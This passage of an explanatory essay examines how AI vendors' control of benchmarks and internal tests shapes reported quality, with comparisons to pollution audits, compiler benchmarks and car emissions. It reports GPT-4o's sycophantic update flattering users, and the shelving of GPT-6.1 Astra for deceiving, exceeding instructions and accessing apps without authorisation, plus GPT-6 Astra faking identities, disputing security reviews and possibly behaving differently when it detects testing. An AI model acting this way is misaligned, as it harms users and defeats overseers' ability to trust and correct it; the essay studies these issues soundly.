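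This practice inflates scores through luck, just as publishing the best of ten test runs does. Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points, and other companies' models ranked between them. The larger developers also received much more data from the site, which they could use to train models that its visitors would like.

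Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome too. The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test unreleased models and that they had published this policy. They objected that the study's simulation of the advantage relied on unrealistic assumptions. They also argued, reasonably, that private testing helps companies choose the version people prefer. A lucky early score matters less as people cast more votes on the released model, as long as the company releases the version it tested.

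In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena rating of 1,417, then second place, for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version that customers could download was different, and it came 32nd when the Arena added it to the ranking. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as later admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

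In Epoch's comparison of vendor-reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap of the eight models, but that gap was 2.8 points, well within the margin of error. Checking Meta's score on that benchmark would have revealed no problem, even though the company was advertising a conversational rating for a model it did not release. That rating is the clearest case of a vendor publishing a result far better than its product deserved.

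### Missing scores and borrowed ones

Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they choose appear in only one company's announcements. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks. These scores covered only 10.3% of the possible combinations of model version and benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, had scores for 64.2% of the combinations in its smaller table.

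Most of these gaps probably have innocent explanations. No company will test a small chatbot on 148 benchmarks, and some of the tests did not exist when older models came out. But a buyer can't tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and left out a bad result. Chan noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten benchmarks that Anthropic had just used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four.

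Independent testers fill some of the gaps. In the collection Reuel and colleagues analysed, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, often someone other than the developer. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The collection draws partly on public leaderboards, so developer-only results may be more common for newly launched commercial products.

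Both the developer and an outsider had published a score for 180 combinations. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them. Without the settings, a reader who finds a five-point gap between the two scores can't work out what caused it.

To compare its model with others, a developer also needs scores for the competing models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Only eight reports described tests in which the developers had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as their own. Twenty-two took some or all of the competing models' scores from other reports. Eight included a third-party test. Language models extracted these facts and a program checked their quotations, but no person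 has checked the results. The sample goes back to 2020 and includes reports from academic projects as well as companies.

Copying a rival's score can be fair to the rival, which chose the settings behind it and probably chose them well. A competitor who reruns the test may do so carelessly. The bigger risk in copying is that the score is out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it used scores for GPT-4 from a year earlier, although OpenAI had improved the model since. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

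Anthropic had added a footnote about higher reported results for GPT-4, and OpenAI had made the comparison harder by often updating its models without publishing new scores. Chan also thought, after using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better than GPT-4, so the announcement's conclusion was fair even though its comparison did not support it.

### A test that found no significant bias

If developers tuned their models to the benchmarks they publish, or reported only the flattering ones, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this prediction. They gave every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and fitted both to the available scores with this formula:

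score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The researchers then divided recent benchmarks into nine that had appeared in a publication from at least one of eight leading developers and ten that had not. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, using a shared benchmark to put the two estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

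Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year at the time, so the difference equalled two or three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the difference again. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no significant evidence that developers had optimised for these benchmarks or reported them strategically.

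With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. Ho and colleagues do not report how large a difference it could detect. If random differences follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have been significant only at roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units. A gap that size is about five months of progress, enough to change the order of several leading models, since the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other.

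The method also can't detect some kinds of bias. If all developers prepare for a benchmark equally well, every model's score rises and the formula treats the benchmark as easier, so the estimated capabilities stay the same. A benchmark counts as published even if only one of the eight developers reported it, so the method groups companies that had a reason to prepare for it with companies that didn't. Some of the scores also come from Epoch's own tests, where a developer can't hide a bad result.

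Google DeepMind funded the study and two of its employees took part, so a developer had a stake in this research too. Still, the study covered far more models than the individual scandals did. Its result makes it unlikely that publishing a benchmark routinely gives developers an extra year's worth of apparent progress, because the test should have detected an effect that large. Smaller distortions remain possible, as do occasional large ones such as Llama 4, which would hardly affect an average over many models.

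### When a rival wins the vendor's test

A vendor that writes the test has more influence than one that only reports a score, but its product doesn't always score highest. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI does paid professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task, such as preparing a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan, came with the files a person would need to do it.

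Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, doing as well as the expert or better in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so in about four in ten. OpenAI reported that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI could have given accuracy more weight, which many customers would have accepted, and GPT-5 might then have ranked first.

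OpenAI released 220 of the tasks it had written, and Artificial Analysis used them to build its own version, GDPval-AA. It runs every model in the same harness and uses a Google model to pick the better of two anonymous answers, so the ratings compare AI models with each other instead of with human experts. In February 2026 Anthropic used these ratings to promote a competitor to OpenAI's own product, advertising that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten GPT-5.2 by about 144 points. With that lead, the grader would prefer Claude's work about 70% of the time.

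These results are evidence against the idea that companies write tests only to win them. But OpenAI also had reasons to publish a test it lost. GDPval advertised the usefulness of AI in general, and OpenAI could later use the same test to show its own progress, as it did in December 2025 when it announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons.

Models from other companies also led the CursorBench rankings that Cursor published after SpaceX bought it. But we can't tell from a few such cases how often a vendor loses badly on its own test and doesn't publish the results.

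Smaller markets show a milder pattern. Artifex's *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium* (2026) looks at software that extracts text from documents. On three benchmarks in September 2026, the benchmark's creators had a product in second or third place. Artifex's innocent explanation is that teams often write a benchmark because existing ones ignore a problem they care about, and that they have usually built a product to solve it.

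### Claims about finished products

Vendors of specialised software often promise quality without giving buyers a test score. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, its legal research tool. Its competitor Thomson Reuters told lawyers that its own tools avoided invented answers by relying on trusted legal material. These promises were valuable to lawyers because a court may penalise them for citing an invented case.

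Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such products in *Hallucination-Free?*, using about 200 legal questions and a preregistered plan. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%. The specialised tools were more reliable than a general chatbot, but less reliable than their advertising claimed.

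LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that each linked citation led to a real document, not that every answer was correct. That is a fair reading of the exact words, but a link to a real case is of little use if the case does not support the answer, and a busy lawyer could easily have taken "hallucination-free" to mean more than that.

Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate. Magesh and colleagues had judged only 42% of its answers to be accurate and complete. The company based its figure on the way customers used the product, whereas the researchers had included questions with false premises and other traps. The difference in questions could explain much of the gap, but Thomson Reuters did not publish its test, so nobody outside the company could check.

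Vendors can also decide whether an independent test happens. Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the researchers use the Westlaw tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. After critics complained that they had picked the wrong product, the company gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

The evaluation company Vals AI published another comparison of legal research tools in October 2025. Three specialised products and ChatGPT all scored higher than a group of lawyers working without AI. This suggests that the technology had improved, though the questions and grading differed from those in the earlier study. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the comparison could not show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested had improved.

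## When do a vendor's internal tests miss what users experience?

A vendor's internal tests can miss a drop in quality because none of them covers it, or because it affects too few requests to noticeably change the average score. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly explained how a worse product got past their checks. Outsiders can't verify most of the details, but the companies had little to gain from making up these failures.

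### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updates the model behind ChatGPT without renaming it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several "reward signals" and decides how much each one counts. One signal may reflect whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it.

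For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

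OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff also tried the model in conversation, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they did not explicitly report. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured it.

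A few testers were uneasy about the new version of GPT‑4o, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were good. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

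By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the product's standing instructions to its model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Why users' approval did not correct the offline tests

The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because they had no test for it. An A/B test can often fill this kind of gap, because users respond to the whole product, including qualities nobody thought to test. Cursor compares its offline scores with live results for much the same reason.

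OpenAI's A/B test partly measured what the company had just trained the model to produce. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. After training on thumbs ratings, the model would probably get better ratings whether or not its answers had improved. Both the training and the test favoured answers that people enjoyed at the time, so the test was unlikely to reveal a bias that the training had introduced. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

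Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose 97 users in 100 find the new version slightly more pleasant, while it encourages a dangerous impulse in the other three. Approval rises, possibly even among those three. People can't explain what bothered them with a thumbs-down, but they could after the full release.

OpenAI changed its release rules afterwards. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to its staff's impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Under the new rules, such problems could block a release even when the A/B test looked good.

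This seems a sensible response, but expert testers have their own tastes and may hold back an update that users would have been right to prefer. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how reliably their unease predicts a problem.

### Faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, some Anthropic customers complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three faults in the systems that run the models.

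The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic among servers, a routine change that accidentally made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third could make a model skip the most likely next token.

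About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A fault can reach that many people even if it affects few requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of being affected (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual harm was less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

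A rare fault would barely change a benchmark score. Suppose a model normally solves 75% of 500 tasks. If 0.8% of the tasks go to the wrong server and the model fails all of them, its expected score falls by 0.6 percentage points, well within the standard error of a single run, which is about 2 points.

Anthropic gives several other reasons why its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test after making one. The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the systems serving customers. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the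 increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's notices in early September mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025). That description was fair for most of August, and the notice did add that the impact had grown from 29 August. But a customer would probably have reacted differently to the 16% peak or the 30% of Claude Code users affected. Anthropic published both figures when it closed the incident, which its *Model output quality* (2025) dates to 17 September.

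Anthropic then developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It said it would also run quality checks continuously on its live systems and develop better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Six months later, customers were complaining about Claude Code. The problems they described varied widely depending on when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in changes to the product around the models.

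On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for an answer that the program seemed to have frozen. Its internal tests had shown much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort and slightly worse results, but Anthropic misjudged how much customers would mind the decline. The company made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on medium. Anyone looking only at usage figures might have concluded that they were happy with it. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

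The second change, on 26 March, was meant to speed up resuming a session after more than an hour's break by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long, and two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside Anthropic, made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

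On 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers under about 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of them, the word limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

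A drop that small is hard to detect. At a success rate of 75%, a tester would need about 1,700 independent attempts with each version before a 3-point difference was twice its standard error, though running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. When a vendor runs many evaluations, the score on one of them may also fall a few points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models did worse on the same evaluation.

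Anthropic did not say what share of users or requests the three changes affected, but it said they did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. An outside tester running Claude through the API in a separate harness would therefore have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's customers were getting worse results.

The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as customers. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

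### When does a complaint count as evidence?

In both episodes, customers noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. The company began investigating the Claude Code reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Engineers can't easily repair a fault, or check that a repair has worked, until they can reproduce it.

When the vendor's dashboard is the accepted measure of quality, people treat a customer's complaint as an anecdote until an internal test reproduces the fault. The customer can't run that test, because only the vendor knows which server handled a request or which experiments were running at the time. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) describes users who assumed that the problem was their own. The article also accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product, which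 is unfair in the case of the first change, because a message inside Claude Code had explained the new default.

Vendors are right that complaints are a noisy measure of quality. Suppose 100,000 customers each give an assistant 20 tasks a week, and it has a 75% chance of solving each one. Each week, it will solve 11 or fewer for about 4,000 of them, purely by chance. If a few hundred of those customers complain online, the product will seem to have got worse even though it hasn't changed. Customers may also set harder tasks as they come to trust an assistant, or pay more attention to its mistakes after reading other people's complaints. Even experienced users' impressions can be wrong, as the developers in METR's early-2025 experiment badly misjudged how AI had affected their working time.

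Anthropic said in both of its accounts that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems", as Willison (2026) put it after the second episode. But we can't infer from these two cases how often complaints are right, because a company has much more reason to publish a detailed explanation when it finds a fault than when it investigates and finds nothing.

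Complaints are better evidence when their number suddenly rises, or when someone supplies an example that others can reproduce. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted such examples helped it find the 2026 faults. OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o was easier to recognise, because the update reached all its users within two days and many people could see the change in the model's manner.

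### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

These episodes can't show how often, when nothing has gone wrong, work passes a test but isn't good enough to use. METR measured this for coding by asking software maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs from five models, covering 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each repair. Most of the repairs had passed the automatic checks.

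METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so expert judgement is noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's repairs, its adjusted rate was 50%.

After this adjustment, the automatic pass rate was still about 24 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate (standard error 2.7 points), down from about 35 points without it. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the checks would not have been accepted.

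Some rejections were about style or a project's coding standards, which many customers would not care about. Other rejected repairs passed the automatic checks but broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. GPT-5 also wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models in the study. A vendor that looks only at the pass rate would miss all of this.

Automatic checks can also reject good work, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. METR had the maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the checks, and they found a valid repair for only one of the 27 tasks covered. Correcting for wrongly rejected repairs made little difference to the results, although the sample was small.

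METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. Better instructions might have prevented many rejections. The reviews were also less realistic because the maintainers lacked some of their usual automatic tools. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

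Pass rates rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but METR considers this only weak evidence that the gap is widening. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap may differ for current models. The FrontierCode results suggest that even leading models often fall short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks, but the results don't show how many of the failed solutions would have passed ordinary checks.

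### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A vendor's own tests can also stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

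On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It also went beyond its assigned task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

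According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks might reward both traits, since a model that ignores restrictions may finish more tasks. OpenAI needed a separate test to notice the unauthorised behaviour.

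In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress. By September 2026, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even before the company used it internally. The shelving is what we would expect if OpenAI had kept its promise after the GPT-4o episode. But the company was also under outside pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

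The decision was commercially awkward because it became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not decide whether such a model is safe enough to release. Another company might release a model with the same test results, especially if it was trailing its rivals.

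OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. On the day the shelving became public, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the results concerning, because the model showed uncertainty about this and had attacked even targets it described as real.

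## What happened in other industries where sellers controlled the test?

In other industries where sellers controlled a test, the results usually favoured them, but by very different amounts. Paying for a bond rating raised it by about a fifth of a category, while some cars emit five times as much carbon dioxide on the road as in the official test. Most of this evidence comes from comparing existing results, but in one case researchers ran an experiment that changed who chose and paid the tester.

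### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its dirtier factories to send the pollution regulator a yearly audit. Under a system the state's High Court set up in 1996, the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The court's safeguards require audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, bar any firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

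Hardly anyone trusted the results of factories' pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a full audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 factories in two regions to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways.

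1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

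Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Auditors who invent a reading have a reason to put it slightly below the legal limit, where it shows compliance without looking too good to be true. The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

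| System | Auditors' reports | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the independent readings showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from a better set of auditors.

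Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its power unless it was far over the limit, so factories slightly over it had less to fear from an honest report.

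Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment alone. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people repeating the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

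When factories in the Gujarat experiment chose and paid the people who took the measurements, more than a quarter of the readings were false, even though the factories did not write the test or set the limits. An AI vendor has similar influence when it hires an outside firm to test its product and can hire a different one next time. The score may still be accurate, but the Gujarat result gives buyers a reason to ask who chose the tester and whether anyone repeated the test.

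### Compilers that recognise the benchmark

Computer makers have run their own speed tests for decades without a regulator. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit whose members include AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, according to Colfax's *SPEC Benchmarks* (2024). Its processor benchmarks are mostly real programs, which SPEC distributes as source code. A seller uses a program called a compiler to translate them into instructions for its own machine, then times them and reports the results. Each seller therefore controls how it runs the test, but shares control of the test's design with its rivals.

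SPEC's first set of benchmarks, in 1989, contained ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99% of its time on one line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a computing textbook, describes how several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed up that line. On an IBM workstation, an improved compiler made matrix300 run more than nine times faster but had almost no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The machine then ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, and the other programs only 30 to 140 times as fast.

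To calculate an overall score for ten programs, SPEC multiplies their results and takes the tenth root. A ninefold gain on one program therefore raises the overall score by about 25% (9^0.1 ≈ 1.25). SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next set of programs, in 1992.

The results were genuine. The new compilers rearranged the calculation so the processor fetched data from memory less often, which also helps other programs that multiply large matrices. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, counted this among the "natural improvements in compilers", but said benchmarks also degrade because compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them".

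In 2024, SPEC ruled on an Intel compiler that sped up xalancbmk, a program that converts documents from one format to another and is one of ten in a benchmark suite. It concluded that the compiler used prior knowledge of the program's code and data, and that the method had "narrow applicability". SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 published results, mostly for one generation of Intel's server chips, and stopped publishing new results obtained in this way. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that the method could raise the overall score by 9%, which would require making xalancbmk run more than twice as fast.

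ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares two servers. The one with newer, faster Intel chips won on nine of the ten programs but lost on xalancbmk because its compiler no longer contained the special method. ServeTheHome also notes that SPEC added its warnings only after Intel had removed the method and launched the newer chips. By then, the inflated scores had been public for some time.

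SPEC's rules for its latest benchmarks, released in May 2026, ban such "benchmark specials" and explain how to identify one. A method normally passes if it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. Further criteria apply if there is evidence that the method relies on information from the benchmark itself. Sellers may publish a "peak" score, with compiler settings chosen separately for each program, but they must also disclose a "base" score that uses the same settings for every program.

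SPEC has no independent auditor. It assumes that testers are honest and relies on competitors to catch those who aren't. When a company advertises a score, any SPEC member can request the full record of the run, which the company must provide within ten working days. Rivals may then publicly point out, for example, that the winning machine needed twice as many chips.

AI developers have no shared body with comparable powers, although OpenAI, Datacurve and others have publicly criticised each other's coding tests. Their problem is also harder to police. An engineer can measure the effect of a compiler method by switching it off, but nobody can easily do the same with a language model's memory of a published bug fix. Researchers have to infer what the model has memorised from its answers, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

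### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in the company's diesel cars detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. In ordinary driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software and later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

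The company controlled the product during the test, though not the test procedure. Researchers discovered the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena was a similar but milder case. An AI model may also behave differently when tested even if nobody programmed it to, as GPT-6 Astra may have done.

Official carbon dioxide figures have diverged from actual emissions without any such software. The European Union limits the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. *Mind the Gap!*, a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says that carmakers paid the organisations that ran the tests and could get unrealistically low results because the procedures were lax.

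Cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) report *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. This cut the gap to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, but it then started growing again.

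Since 2021 the EU has also required new cars with combustion engines to carry a device that records how much fuel they use. Data from about 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, show a gap between official and real-world fuel use of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Drivers who log their fuel on a German website report a smaller gap of 11–12% over the same years, but it also grew.

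Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap between official and actual emissions, mainly because the official calculation assumes people drive them on battery power more than they do. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes the battery covers 80% of the distance, the official figure is 30 grams. If the battery actually covers 20%, the car emits 120 grams. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure. For 2024, actual emissions were about six times the official figure, 145 grams compared with 24, according to the Transport & Environment analysis in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

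These gaps have made progress look faster than it was. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars in the EU fell by 28%, while the ICCT estimates that real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all the real reduction came from sales of electric cars. Among non-electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by only 1%.

The EU adjusted its assumption about how much plug-in hybrids run on battery power in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled and that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections. The carmakers argue that customers now drive more on battery power, which the ICCT disputes. Sellers can thus influence a public authority's test by lobbying over when and how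 to revise it.

For AI, the fuel monitors are probably more relevant than the new laboratory test. They record how ordinary people use the product, and a public agency publishes the data. AI vendors also have a lot of data on how their products perform in use, but they decide whether anyone else sees it. When server faults affected Claude in 2025, customers had to wait for Anthropic to tell them how many requests had gone wrong.

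### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

A drug manufacturer that sponsors a trial can often influence what its product is compared with, which patients take part and whether the results are published. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with studies that had other funding. The paper was written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

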